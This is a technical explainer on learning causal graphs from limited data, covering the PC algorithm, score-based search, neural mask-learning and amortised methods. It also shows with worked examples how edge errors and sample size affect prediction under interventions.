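# Learning causal graphs from limited data, and how graph errors affect prediction under interventions

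## Causal graphs, interventions and two kinds of prediction

A causal graph shows which variables in a system directly cause which others. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause (a parent) to its effect (a child). In the standard setting, the arrows never form a loop, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. People use these graphs to predict the effect of an action before taking it, such as how a price rise would affect sales. Experts sometimes know a system well enough to draw its graph, but often the graph must be estimated from data. This is called causal structure learning, or causal discovery.

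A causal graph estimated from a finite sample rarely matches the true graph exactly, and a model that relies on the estimate can predict badly after an intervention. The size of the prediction error depends on which arrows are wrong and on what the model is predicting.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, call one variable a direct cause of another if forcing the first to a different value, while holding every other variable in the set fixed, can change the distribution of the second. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables are in the set. Adding a variable that sits between the two may turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

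### Mechanisms, and what an intervention removes

A structural causal model turns the diagram into something one can compute with. In the form that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out, there is one equation per variable:

V_j = f_j(parents of V_j, ε_j)

The term ε_j is noise from outside the system. The equation and its noise together make up the variable's mechanism, and they fix its conditional distribution given its parents. If the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes, the joint distribution is a product of these conditionals:

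p(v_1, …, v_p) = p(v_1 | parents of V_1) × … × p(v_p | parents of V_p)

Here p is the number of variables, n is the number of samples, and d is the largest number of parents of any variable; p followed by a bracket denotes a probability. The product greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. An unrestricted distribution over 20 binary variables has 2²⁰ − 1 free parameters, which is over a million, but 80 are enough if no variable has more than two parents.

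So far this is ordinary statistics. The causal content comes from an assumption that Wang and colleagues call autonomy, which is that an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. This assumption can fail, since a treatment may also change how a patient behaves or how the clinic measures the outcome. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), a review and comparison of algorithms, gives the example of a gene knockout with off-target effects, which one would have to model as a simultaneous intervention on every gene it affects.

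Now take three variables in a chain, X → Y → Z. The product is

p(x, y, z) = p(x) p(y | x) p(z | y)

The intervention do(Z = z) sets Z to the value z from outside and cuts its dependence on Y. One factor drops out and the other two stay:

p(x, y | do(Z = z)) = p(x) p(y | x)

The same deletion works in any acyclic graph, and statisticians know the result as the truncated factorisation or the g-formula. (There are gentler interventions too. A shift intervention adds something to a variable and leaves its link to its parents in place.)

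The intervention do(Z = z) leaves the factor p(y | x) unchanged, so a predictor of Y from X works as well as before. The distribution p(y | z) is instead derived from the factors by Bayes' rule, as p(z | y) p(y) / p(z). The intervention removes p(z | y), so the value of Z no longer carries any information about Y.

For example, suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1, Y is X plus noise, and Z is Y plus noise, where both noises are Gaussian with variance 1. In undisturbed data, the best prediction of Y is X from X alone, 2Z/3 from Z alone, and (X + Z)/2 from both. The mean squared errors are as follows.

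| Prediction of Y | No intervention | do(Z = 0) | do(Z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2Z/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 6 |
| (X + Z)/2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

The child Z is a better predictor than the parent X until someone intervenes on Z. Even setting Z to its own average makes predictions that use it less accurate. But in undisturbed data, the predictor that uses only the parent (first row) has twice the error of the one that uses everything.

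The stability in that first row holds in general. *Causal Structure Learning* states that a variable's distribution given its parents stays constant under arbitrary interventions on the other variables, and that the parents are the only set with this property. The guarantee does not cover interventions on Y itself, which replace the mechanism the prediction relies on. It also requires the complete parent set. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves that when one parent is unobserved and its distribution shifts, the target's distribution given the remaining parents may shift too, even though the mechanism has not changed. A learned graph that is missing an arrow from a parent to the target creates the same risk, although in that case the omitted parent is in the data.

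### Predicting an effect and predicting a value

"Prediction under interventions" covers two different tasks.

Effect prediction asks how an outcome will be distributed after a stated intervention. Wang and colleagues use a job-training programme as their example. Motivated people are likelier to enrol and likelier to find work anyway, so comparing participants with non-participants exaggerates what the programme does. A graph with an arrow from motivation to enrolment points to the remedy, which is to compare people of equal motivation and then average over the population. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, state the general recipe. To get the effect of X on Y, where Y is not itself a parent of X, adjust for the parents of X:

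p(y | do(X = x)) = Σ p(y | x, parents of X) p(parents of X)

The sum is over the values of the parents. If Y is a parent of X, the result is p(y), because intervening on an effect does not change its cause.

Value prediction under shift is closer to ordinary machine learning. After an intervention has changed the data, the analyst predicts a missing variable in each new case from the other variables, which are observed. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) test models this way in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, predicting each variable from the rest under interventions that were absent from training.

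The two tasks also call for different computations. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, describes answering a what-if question by setting the variable, predicting its children, and feeding those predictions to the next mechanisms until the target is reached. When all the target's parents are observed and only the target is missing, it can be predicted directly from them. An all-variables model, which uses every available variable whether causal or not, fails on the what-if question. In the chain above, the best prediction of Z from X and Y is Y, with no weight on X. If X is raised by one and Y is held fixed, the model predicts no change in Z, but in reality Y also rises by one, and Z rises with it.

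The argument for predicting a target's value from its parents alone concerns worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a set of predictors given which the target's distribution is the same in every environment. The parents are such a set if no intervention acts on the target. They prove that regressing on this set minimises the largest error over all new environments that keep that conditional distribution. In their example, the target has a child whose coefficient differs between environments. If the coefficients centre on zero, pooling the data and using every variable is always worse, on average over new environments, than regressing on the invariant set. If they centre on another value, pooling is worse only if the coefficient varies enough. A child that behaves similarly in every environment can therefore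 be worth including. They stress that whether the conditional distribution will stay the same in a new environment cannot be tested with the training data.

The two tasks depend on different parts of the graph, so one wrong arrow can cause errors in one task but not the other. Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z and the learned graph reverses the first arrow, giving X ← Y → Z. The model then wrongly predicts that do(X = x) has no effect on Y or Z. But it still predicts Z from Y, the correct parent, and this prediction stays equally accurate however X is changed. Now suppose the learned graph reverses only the second arrow, giving X → Y ← Z. X has no parents in either graph, so the adjustment formula still gives the right effect of X on Y. But anyone predicting the value of Y from its parents would now include Z, which leads to the result in the bottom row of the table.

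### What the data can settle

Observational data come from watching a system, and interventional data come from acting on it. Mooij and colleagues give the example of weather stations, whose altitude and mean temperature are correlated. Watching the stations gives the joint distribution of these two variables, but we need an intervention or knowledge of physics to establish that heating a station would not lower its altitude.

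How little watching can settle is clearest with two Gaussian variables. Suppose Y = αX + E, where E is Gaussian noise independent of X. Mooij and colleagues show that X = βY + E′ then gives exactly the same joint distribution, with E′ independent of Y and

β = α var(X) / (α² var(X) + var(E))

With α and both variances equal to 1, β is 1/2. The two models fit any sample equally well but predict different effects of interventions. Under do(Y = 2), the mean of X is 0 in the true model and 1 in the reversed one.

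Larger graphs have the same problem. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. The chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are in the same class, since both imply that X and Z are independent given Y. The collider X → Y ← Z is in a different class, because X and Z are independent to begin with and become dependent given Y. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) shows that, for linear models with Gaussian noise and no cycles, two graphs can produce the same set of distributions exactly when they are Markov equivalent. For these models, more data of the same kind therefore can't distinguish between graphs in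 the same class.

Other kinds of data or stronger assumptions can recover the direction of cause and effect. *Guide, Not Bind* (2026) lists interventional or temporal data, non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear mechanisms, and the special case in which every noise term has the same variance. In the example just given, the reversed model needs noise variances of 2 and 1/2, so an analyst who knew the two were equal could reject it, but analysts seldom know this. One of the best methods that Mooij and colleagues tested assumes instead that the effect is some function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. It regresses each variable on the other and picks the direction in which the residuals depend less on the supposed cause. On 100 real cause-effect pairs, it was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points.

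Inferring a graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from effects that cancel. Let Y be X plus noise, and let Z be Y − X plus noise. X affects Z along two routes of equal and opposite strength, so X and Z are independent. A method that relies on independences will therefore return X → Y ← Z, which omits the arrow X → Z and reverses Y → Z, however large the sample is. Exact cancellation is rare; Wang and colleagues note that unfaithful distributions have measure zero. Near-cancellation is far more common, so some results assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence implied by the graph to exceed a threshold λ.

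### Counting errors and edges

The structural errors in a learned graph are extra, missing and reversed edges, compared with the true graph. The usual score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) defines as the total number of these errors. Some researchers count a reversal as two errors, a deletion plus an addition, and *Learning directed acyclic graphs via bootstrap aggregating* (2014) compares the variants. Peters and Bühlmann also define SHD for partly directed graphs, so it can be used to compare equivalence classes. For example, the SHD between the chain and the fork is 1, but the SHD between their equivalence classes is 0 because both graphs belong to the same class.

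SHD gives every mistake the same weight, which makes it a poor guide to prediction. Peters and Bühlmann give an example in which an extra edge and a reversed edge each score 1, but only the reversed edge leads to incorrect interventional distributions. They proposed the structural intervention distance (SID) to count errors of this kind.

Density is the number of edges a graph has relative to its size. An acyclic graph on p variables can have at most p(p − 1)/2 edges. Most simulations draw random Erdős–Rényi graphs by putting the variables in an order and including each forward arrow independently with the same probability. The label ER-k gives the density, but papers define k in two ways. In *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025), ER1, ER2 and ER4 graphs have p, 2p and 4p expected edges. *Federated Causal Discovery From Interventions* (2022)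 uses the same convention, so its ER-2 graphs on 20 variables have 40 expected edges. In *NOTREKS* (2026), k is the average number of neighbours (parents and children together), so an ER-2 graph on 20 variables would have half as many expected edges, 20.

Even under the more common convention, a fixed k gives a smaller share of the possible edges as the number of variables grows. An ER-2 graph has 21% of them at 20 variables and 4% at 100. k also differs from d. Variables in an ER-2 graph have two parents on average, but the last variable in the order has four on average, and the largest parent set is often bigger still.

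### The two gaps

Scherrer and colleagues fit one model with the correct parents of every variable and another that learns its parents, and they compute a bound on performance from the process that generated the data. Three errors of this kind are enough to separate what a wrong graph costs from what a small sample costs. Let R(learned, n) be the prediction error of a learned-graph model, whose parents come from the data, and R(true, n) that of a true-graph model, which has the correct parents and the same n samples for fitting its mechanisms. Let R* be the error with the correct parents and the exact mechanisms, the best that a model restricted to parents can do. Then

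R(learned, n) − R* = [R(learned, n) − R(true, n)] + [R(true, n) − R*]

The first bracket is the gap between the learned graph and the true one. The second is the gap between a model fitted on n samples and the best possible one, and it remains even when every arrow is right. In the chain, predicting Y from X has R* = 1, and estimating the one coefficient from 100 samples adds about 0.01 to the error. A learned graph that wrongly includes Z as a second parent of Y adds about 2.5 under do(Z = 3), even if its coefficients are fitted well. Without an intervention, the same mistake lowers the error by about 0.5, so the first bracket can be negative.

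## How a graph is estimated from a finite sample, and where errors enter

Analysts usually learn a graph through a series of independence tests, a search for the graph with the best penalised score, neural networks with adjustable masks on their inputs, or a network already trained on simulated systems. Each method has some threshold for how strong an association in the sample must be to count as an edge. With few samples the threshold has to be high, so the method misses weak edges, and lowering it adds false ones. Reversed edges arise differently, and a method can find every edge but still get the directions wrong.

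### Independence tests: the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, takes a table of observational data and returns a Markov equivalence class, drawn as a graph in which only some edges have arrowheads. It assumes faithfulness, no cycles and no hidden common causes. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes the algorithm in three steps.

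1. Start with an undirected edge between every pair of variables. Test each pair for independence with nothing held fixed, and delete the edge if the test finds none of the dependence an edge would need. Then test the surviving pairs again, conditioning on one neighbour of either variable, then on two, and so on until no variable has enough neighbours left. Whenever an edge goes, save the set S that separated the pair.
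2. Look at every triple X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not adjacent. If Y is not in the set that separated X from Z, make the triple a collider, X → Y ← Z.
3. Orient other edges where only one direction is possible. If X → Y – Z and X and Z are not adjacent, the second edge must be Y → Z, because the other direction would create a new collider. Two similar rules rule out cycles and further colliders.

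Conditioning on neighbours is enough because two variables with no edge between them are independent given the parents of one of them. Those parents are still neighbours as long as the algorithm hasn't deleted a true edge. If every independence decision is correct and faithfulness holds, the output is the equivalence class of the true graph.

With a real sample, statistical tests make those decisions. In linear models with Gaussian noise, independence given S is equivalent to a partial correlation of zero, as Jamshidi, Ganassali and Kiyavash (2023), in *On sample complexity of conditional independence testing with Von Mises estimator*, point out. The partial correlation r is the correlation between X and Y that remains after regressing both on S. Fisher's test, the usual default for continuous data, keeps the edge if

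√(n − |S| − 3) · |artanh r| > 1.96

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and artanh r = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is close to r when r is small. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level α of 0.05, meaning that when there is no dependence, the test wrongly finds one in 5% of samples.

The test detects a true correlation 80% of the time when the left-hand side averages about 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.802. With no conditioning, a correlation of 0.1 requires n = 3 + (2.802/0.1003)², or about 783 samples. A correlation of 0.05 requires about 3,140, because halving the correlation roughly quadruples the required sample size. With 100 samples, the test would keep an edge with correlation 0.1 only 17% of the time.

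In Fisher's formula, each conditioning variable reduces the effective sample size by one, which matters at n = 20 but hardly at n = 1,000. Tests on categorical data lose power much faster. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, note that the number of cells in the contingency table grows exponentially with the size of the conditioning set. Five binary conditioning variables split the data into 32 subgroups, so 1,000 samples leave an average of about 31 in each.

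PC also deletes a true edge if any one of its tests on that edge fails to detect dependence. If X has six neighbours besides Y, PC may test the edge between X and Y with up to 64 conditioning sets drawn from X's neighbours alone. Its typical error in small samples is therefore a missing edge, and variables with many neighbours are the most likely to lose edges.

A smaller α makes PC miss more true edges but leaves fewer extra ones. At n = 783, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 from 80% to 59%. A graph with 100 variables and 100 true edges has 4,850 pairs that should have no edge. Such a pair keeps its edge only if the test on the right separating set wrongly rejects independence. Provided PC gets as far as testing that set, the expected number of extra edges is at most about 240 at α = 0.05 and 49 at α = 0.01. The actual numbers are usually lower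 because PC tests most pairs several times, and any of those tests can remove the edge.

Users of PC therefore treat α as a tuning parameter, and it is a poor guide to the error rate of the whole graph. Averin and colleagues report that most software does not correct for the hundreds or thousands of tests in one run. Dividing α by the worst-case number of tests would be far too strict, but some variants control the expected share of false edges. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, argue from simulations that the results are rather insensitive to α. This can't hold for edges near the detection limit, but it is plausible when most true edges are strong, because a partial correlation of 0.5 passes a single test at n = 100 almost every time at either level.

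All this assumes that the data suit Fisher's test, which can miss nonlinear dependences. Kernel tests, which compare the variables in a richer feature space, can detect many of these, but the standard version takes time proportional to n³. Jamshidi and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous variables and without further assumptions, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate below α has at most probability α of detecting any given dependence.

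### How one wrong decision spreads

Suppose the links in the earlier chain X → Y → Z are weaker, with a correlation of 0.3 between X and Y and between Y and Z. The correlation between X and Z is the product, 0.09. With enough data, PC first finds that X and Z are dependent, then that they are independent given Y, and saves the set {Y}. Since Y is in the saved set, step 2 correctly leaves the triple without arrowheads.

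Detecting either link 80% of the time takes about 85 samples, but detecting the 0.09 correlation between X and Z as reliably takes about 970. At n = 100, the first round of tests correctly deletes the edge between X and Z about 86% of the time, but the saved set is then empty. Because Y is not in that set, step 2 returns the collider X → Y ← Z if both links survive. This happens in a little over half of samples at n = 100 and in nearly three quarters at n = 200, because 200 samples are usually enough to detect the two links but not the weak dependence between X and Z. The resulting graph has the right edges, but one arrow is reversed, making Z a parent of Y. This is the same mistake that caused the large prediction error under do(Z = 3).

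Step 3 can spread the error from a false collider to other edges. Suppose the true graph is a fork X ← Y → Z with another cause W → Y. The same mistake gives X → Y ← Z, and if the tests involving W are correct, the first orientation rule then orients the remaining edge as Y → W, so all three arrows are backwards.

When PC wrongly deletes one edge, it can also fail to remove another that should go. Colombo and Maathuis construct a case with five variables in which X₂ and X₄ have no edge between them in the true graph and are independent given X₁ and X₃. One test wrongly finds X₃ and X₄ independent, so PC deletes the edge between them. If it does so before it gets to X₂ and X₄, then X₃ is no longer a neighbour of X₄, and since X₁ is not a neighbour of X₂, neither X₂ nor X₄ has both X₁ and X₃ as neighbours. PC therefore never tests whether X₂ and X₄ are independent given X₁ and X₃, and it wrongly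 keeps the edge between them.

If PC tests the pairs in the other order, the extra edge disappears. The output therefore depends on the order of the columns in the data file, which has no causal meaning. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the expression levels of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orderings of the columns. Each run gave about 5,000 edges, of which roughly 1,500 appeared in every run and some 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs.

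PC-stable finishes all tests with conditioning sets of one size before it updates the lists of neighbours. This makes the undirected edges independent of the order of the variables, but it does not restore edges that the tests wrongly deleted.

For colliders, they propose a majority rule. The algorithm searches for every set of neighbours that separates X from Z, instead of relying on the first one it finds, and declares Y a collider only if Y is in fewer than half of these sets. In one of their examples, a false independence gives the separating sets {X₂}, {X₄} and {X₂, X₄} for the pair X₁ and X₃. The original algorithm may use {X₄} and wrongly make X₂ a collider. The majority rule avoids this error because X₂ is in two of the three sets. A more conservative version, which orients a triple only if the middle variable is in all of the sets or none of them, would leave this triple undecided.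 Neither version helps much in the weak chain above, where {Y} and the empty set both appear to separate X from Z, but both at least leave the triple without arrowheads because Y is in exactly half of the sets.

On finite samples, PC may return colliders that conflict, or a partly directed graph that no acyclic graph fits (*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, 2008). According to *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021), the original algorithm settles a conflict over an edge's direction by processing order, whereas PC-stable draws the edge with arrowheads at both ends. The double-headed edge only records the conflict, so anyone who wants to predict with the graph still has to choose a direction.

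### Penalised scores: BIC and greedy search

A score-based method starts from the same table of data, gives each candidate graph a number, and searches for the graph with the highest one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = ln L − (k/2) ln n

L is the likelihood of the data after fitting that graph's mechanisms, and k is the number of free parameters. Many texts multiply the score by −2, so that lower is better. Adding an edge never lowers the fitted likelihood, so without the penalty a graph with as many edges as possible would always get the best score.

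In linear Gaussian models the effect of one edge has a simple form. If Y already has the parents S, making X another parent changes the score by

−(n/2) ln(1 − r²) − ½ ln n

where r is again the sample partial correlation of X and Y given S. A true partial correlation of 0.1 is worth about 0.5 in log-likelihood at n = 100, against a penalty of 2.3, so BIC usually leaves the edge out. At n = 1,000 it is worth about 5.0 against a penalty of 3.5, and the edge usually goes in. *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning* (2015) concludes from this link to partial correlation that greedy score search and PC use the same basic principle on Gaussian data. The table gives the smallest sample partial correlation that each criterion accepts as an edge, with no conditioning variables.

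| Criterion | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher test, α = 0.05 | 0.196 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Fisher test, α = 0.01 | 0.256 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| BIC | 0.212 | 0.083 | 0.030 |

BIC acts like a test whose α shrinks as the sample grows, from about 0.03 at n = 100 to 0.002 at n = 10,000. PC also needs a shrinking α to recover the right graph in the limit, but the user has to set it. Raising the weight on BIC's penalty has the same effect as lowering α. At n = 100, doubling the penalty raises the partial correlation needed to include an edge from 0.21 to 0.30 and loses more true edges, while halving it lowers the threshold to 0.15 and admits more false ones.

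For categorical variables, the penalty for adding a parent also grows with the number of parents already in the graph. A binary variable with m binary parents needs 2^m parameters, so its first parent adds one parameter and its third adds four. At n = 100, the first parent has to improve the log-likelihood by 2.3 to offset the penalty, and the third by 9.2. Graphs estimated from small samples therefore tend to leave out some parents of variables that have many, even when each parent matters.

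There are far too many graphs to score them all. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no edges and repeatedly makes the single addition that raises the score most. When no addition raises the score, it makes deletions in the same way until no deletion raises it. GES moves between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs because BIC gives every graph in a class the same score in these models. Like PC, it returns a class. *Causal Structure Learning* notes that, for a fixed number of variables, GES finds the right class in the limit of infinite data, even though its search is greedy. GIES extends GES to also use data from known interventions, which can narrow the class down.

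Once GES has found both links in the weak chain, it compares the chain with the collider directly. Both graphs have two edges, so their penalties are equal. If the two links have sample correlations of 0.3, the collider scores higher only when the sample correlation between X and Z is below about 0.05. At n = 100 that happens roughly a third of the time, whereas PC orients a collider whenever the correlation is below 0.196. PC treats a dependence it can't detect as an independence, and then uses it to orient an arrow. GES only compares how well the two graphs fit, but at this sample size their scores differ by less than half a unit on average, so noise often determines which one scores higher.

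A wrong collider can lead GES to add an extra edge. The collider implies that X and Z are independent, so if they are clearly dependent in the data, the search can later add an edge between them to account for the dependence. The deletion phase may remove this edge, but it deletes one edge at a time and is not guaranteed to recover the right graph from a finite sample.

### Neural networks with learnable masks

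In their standard forms, PC and GES use only observational data, so they can identify a graph only up to an equivalence class. Mask-learning methods also use data from interventions, and they return a directed graph. They give each variable a small neural network that predicts it from all the others. A mask of zeros and ones switches off some of the network's inputs, and the inputs left on are the variable's estimated parents. Each input corresponds to a possible arrow in the graph, and the method learns the probability that the input is on while it trains the networks.

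Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, introduced a method of this kind called SDI. ENCO, from Lippe, Cohen and Gavves (2021), in *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints*, refines it, and Scherrer and colleagues use the same alternating procedure for their learned-graph model. ENCO splits the probability of an arrow into two parts:

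P(X_i → X_j) = σ(γ_ij) · σ(θ_ij)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter γ_ij controls whether there is an edge, and θ_ij controls its direction. Since θ_ij = −θ_ji, making one direction more likely makes the other less likely. Training alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, ENCO draws masks at random from the current probabilities and trains the networks on observational data, so that each network learns to predict its variable from many different sets of parents. In the second stage, it freezes the networks and scores graphs on interventional data. It picks an intervention, draws a batch of samples from it, draws between 20 and 100 graphs, and adjusts γ and θ to reduce

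E_I E_X E_C [ Σ_j −ln f_j(X_j given its parents in C) ] + λ_sparse Σ_i Σ_j σ(γ_ij) σ(θ_ij)

The three E's are averages over interventions I, over samples X drawn under that intervention, and over graphs C drawn from the current probabilities. The function f_j is the network's predicted probability for X_j, so the first term measures how badly the sampled graphs predict. The second term adds λ_sparse times the expected number of edges. Lippe and colleagues show that the resulting update for γ_ij strengthens the edge if including it improves the log-likelihood of X_j by more than λ_sparse on average, and otherwise weakens it.

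ENCO learns the direction of an edge by fitting predictors to observational data and testing them on interventional data. In the Gaussian chain of the first section, predicting Y from Z worked well on undisturbed data but failed under do(Z = 3). Graphs with the arrow Z → Y therefore predict badly under interventions on Z, and ENCO lowers that arrow's probability. The true arrow Y → Z passes the test under interventions on Y, because Y still predicts Z. ENCO normally updates θ_ij only from interventions on X_i or X_j, since other interventions provide less information about that edge. If neither variable has interventional data, ENCO uses the other interventions, but the estimate is noisier and not guaranteed to be correct.

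SDI can work even when the target of an intervention is unknown. It predicts that the target is the variable whose likelihood dropped most, and leaves that variable's likelihood out of the score because an intervention changes its target's usual mechanism.

ENCO provably converges to the true graph if there are interventions on every variable, enough data to fit the mechanisms, no hidden common causes, and detectable effects under intervention. Each true edge must also improve the prediction by more than λ_sparse, whatever other permissible parents are included. BIC's penalty for one parameter is ln n/(2n) per sample, which falls from 0.023 at n = 100 to 0.0035 at n = 1,000 and tends to zero, while λ_sparse stays fixed. Lippe and colleagues tried values of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01 on their large graphs. In a linear Gaussian model, those values would exclude edges with partial correlations below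 about 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14. Such edges stay missing however large the sample is, unless the user lowers the penalty, but a penalty that is too low admits false edges based on chance associations.

The effect of limited data depends on whether observational or interventional samples are scarce. With few observational samples, the networks for variables with many parents fit poorly. A true parent then improves the prediction less than it should, and its edge may fall below λ_sparse. Accidental associations in the observational sample do less harm to ENCO than to PC or BIC, because ENCO evaluates edges on separate interventional data, where such associations tend not to hold. Lippe and colleagues found that results on some sparse graphs, including chains, improved slightly with fewer observational samples. They suggest that the spurious associations were stronger and therefore easier to detect.

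With few interventional samples, the comparisons that set γ and θ become noisy, which can leave extra or reversed edges. ENCO keeps an edge in its final graph if σ(γ_ij) and σ(θ_ij) both exceed 0.5. This rules out edges in both directions between two variables but not longer loops, which Lippe and colleagues report do occur with limited data. They remove these loops by finding the ordering of the variables that best agrees with all the learned directions, then dropping edges that run against it. Pooling the evidence this way often corrects a direction learned wrongly from one noisy intervention.

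### Networks trained on simulated systems

The methods so far start from scratch on each dataset. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) introduces AVICI, and *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduces CSIvA. Both methods train a neural network in advance on simulated data. A simulator draws a random graph, gives it random mechanisms, and generates a dataset. The network predicts the graph from the dataset, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the graph the simulator used. After many such rounds, the network can predict the graph for a new dataset directly, without tests or search.

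The input to AVICI is a table with n rows and p columns, plus a marker for each value that an intervention has set. Its layers alternate between comparing variables within each sample and comparing samples within each variable. It then condenses each column into two vectors, one for the variable's role as a cause and one for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from X_i to X_j depends on how well the cause vector of X_i matches the effect vector of X_j. Shuffling the rows changes nothing, and shuffling the columns merely shuffles the answer, so the order-dependence that troubled PC can't arise. Training maximises

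E_G E_D [ ln q(G given D) ]

where G is a simulated graph, D is a dataset generated from it, and q is the probability that the network assigns to G. A network with enough capacity would learn the correct probability of each arrow given the data, but only for systems like those in the simulator.

AVICI treats the arrows as independent given the data, which loses some information. Suppose the data narrow the graph down to the class containing X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, all equally likely. AVICI's best answer is then probability 1/3 for X → Y and 2/3 for Y → X. Keeping the arrows above 0.5 gives X ← Y → Z, which is in the class. But if we sample whole graphs from these probabilities to represent the uncertainty, 2/9 of them have no edge between X and Y, and another 2/9 have arrows both ways. CSIvA avoids this in principle by predicting one entry of the graph at a time, using its earlier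 predictions, so a prediction of X → Y can rule out Y → X.

Neither Lorch and colleagues' method nor CSIvA strictly guarantees a graph without loops. Lorch and colleagues' method can be trained with a constraint that pushes its average prediction towards a loop-free graph. CSIvA has no such constraint, and its developers suggest that loops cause little trouble because the graphs in common tests are sparse.

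These networks have no α or λ to set at the time of use. Instead, the simulated graphs used in training determine how much evidence an edge needs. In an ER-1 graph on 20 variables, with 20 expected edges, about 20 of the 380 possible arrows are present, so a well-trained network should give each arrow a probability of about 5% before seeing data. To raise that probability past 0.5, the data have to be about 18 times as likely under graphs that contain the arrow as under graphs that don't. After training on ER-2 graphs, with 40 expected edges, the required factor is only about 8.5. A small or noisy sample rarely supplies that much evidence for a weak edge, so its probability stays near the base rate and the network misses it. The network misses more edges when the real system is denser than the simulated ones, and adds more false edges when it is sparser. The user can lower the cut-off of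 0.5, which recovers some weak edges and adds some false ones. But no cut-off corrects for a simulator whose mechanisms or noise are unlike the real system's, and a larger sample may then only raise the probability of a wrong arrow.

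## How many samples recovery needs, and what density adds

A learned graph is exactly right only if every decision behind it is right, so the sample size n must be large enough for the hardest decision. Several theorems bound how the required n scales with the number of variables p, the largest number of parents d and the strength of the weakest edge. These bounds leave a constant factor unspecified, so they help compare problems but don't give a sample size for a particular study.

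### Equal noise variances: the roles of p and d

Theorists have the sharpest results for linear Gaussian models in which every noise term has the same variance, so that observational data can identify the whole graph. Gao, Tai and Aragam (2022), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian DAG models*, derive the minimax sample size, which is the number of samples that the best possible method needs on the hardest model in the class. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.) It is of the order

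d log(p/d)

if two other quantities stay fixed. One is b, the smallest absolute value of any coefficient on an edge. The other is M, which limits the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to between 1/M and M.

The formula comes from counting candidate parent sets. Among 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs and about 186 billion sets of eight. The chance of misjudging any one set falls exponentially as n grows, so n only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sets, which is of the order d log(p/d). At p = 100, raising d from 2 to 8 multiplies d log(p/d) by about 2.6, while raising p from 100 to 1,000 with d still at 2 multiplies it by only about 1.6. A study can therefore have many more variables than samples, as long as each variable has few parents.

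Treating M as fixed, however, hides how large it can be. Suppose each variable in a chain is twice the previous one plus noise. With 20 variables, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is more than 500,000 times the smallest, so M is at least 700. The sample size that Gao and colleagues prove sufficient contains a factor of M⁵, or about 200 trillion. Yet this chain should be easy to learn, because each link is strong.

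### Ordering the variables, then finding parents

Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025), in *Learning Gaussian DAG Models Without Condition Number Bounds*, remove the dependence on M. Their algorithm first puts the variables in an order with causes before effects, and then picks each variable's parents from those earlier in the order. If the noise variance is 1, the sample sizes that suffice are of the order

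- d log(p/d) / b⁴ for the ordering
- τ d log(p/d) / b² for the parent sets

The quantity τ is 1 plus the largest sum of squared coefficients on the arrows leaving any one variable. In the chain with coefficients of 2, τ is 5 however long the chain is.

The chain X → Y → Z from the first section, with all coefficients and noise variances equal to 1, shows how the ordering works. The variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. Only a variable without parents has variance 1, so X comes first. Regressing the others on X leaves residual variances of 1 for Y and 2 for Z, so Y comes next.

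The same reasoning works in any graph. Once all of a variable's parents are in the order, regressing on them leaves only the variable's own noise, with variance 1. If a parent is not yet in the order, its noise is independent of every variable that is, so regressing on those variables cannot remove it, and it adds at least b² to the remaining variance. The algorithm tries every set of d variables in the order as predictors, and adds a new variable when some set brings its remaining variance below 1 + b²/2.

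An estimate of a variance near 1 has a standard error of about √(2/n). Reducing this to half the gap, b²/2, takes n = 8/b⁴, which is 128 samples for b = 0.5 and 2,048 for b = 0.25. The true requirement is higher, because the algorithm makes many such comparisons and all of them must be correct. Halving b multiplies the ordering requirement by 16. Weak edges thus increase the number of samples needed much more than extra parents do. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.39 increases it as much as raising d from 2 to 8.

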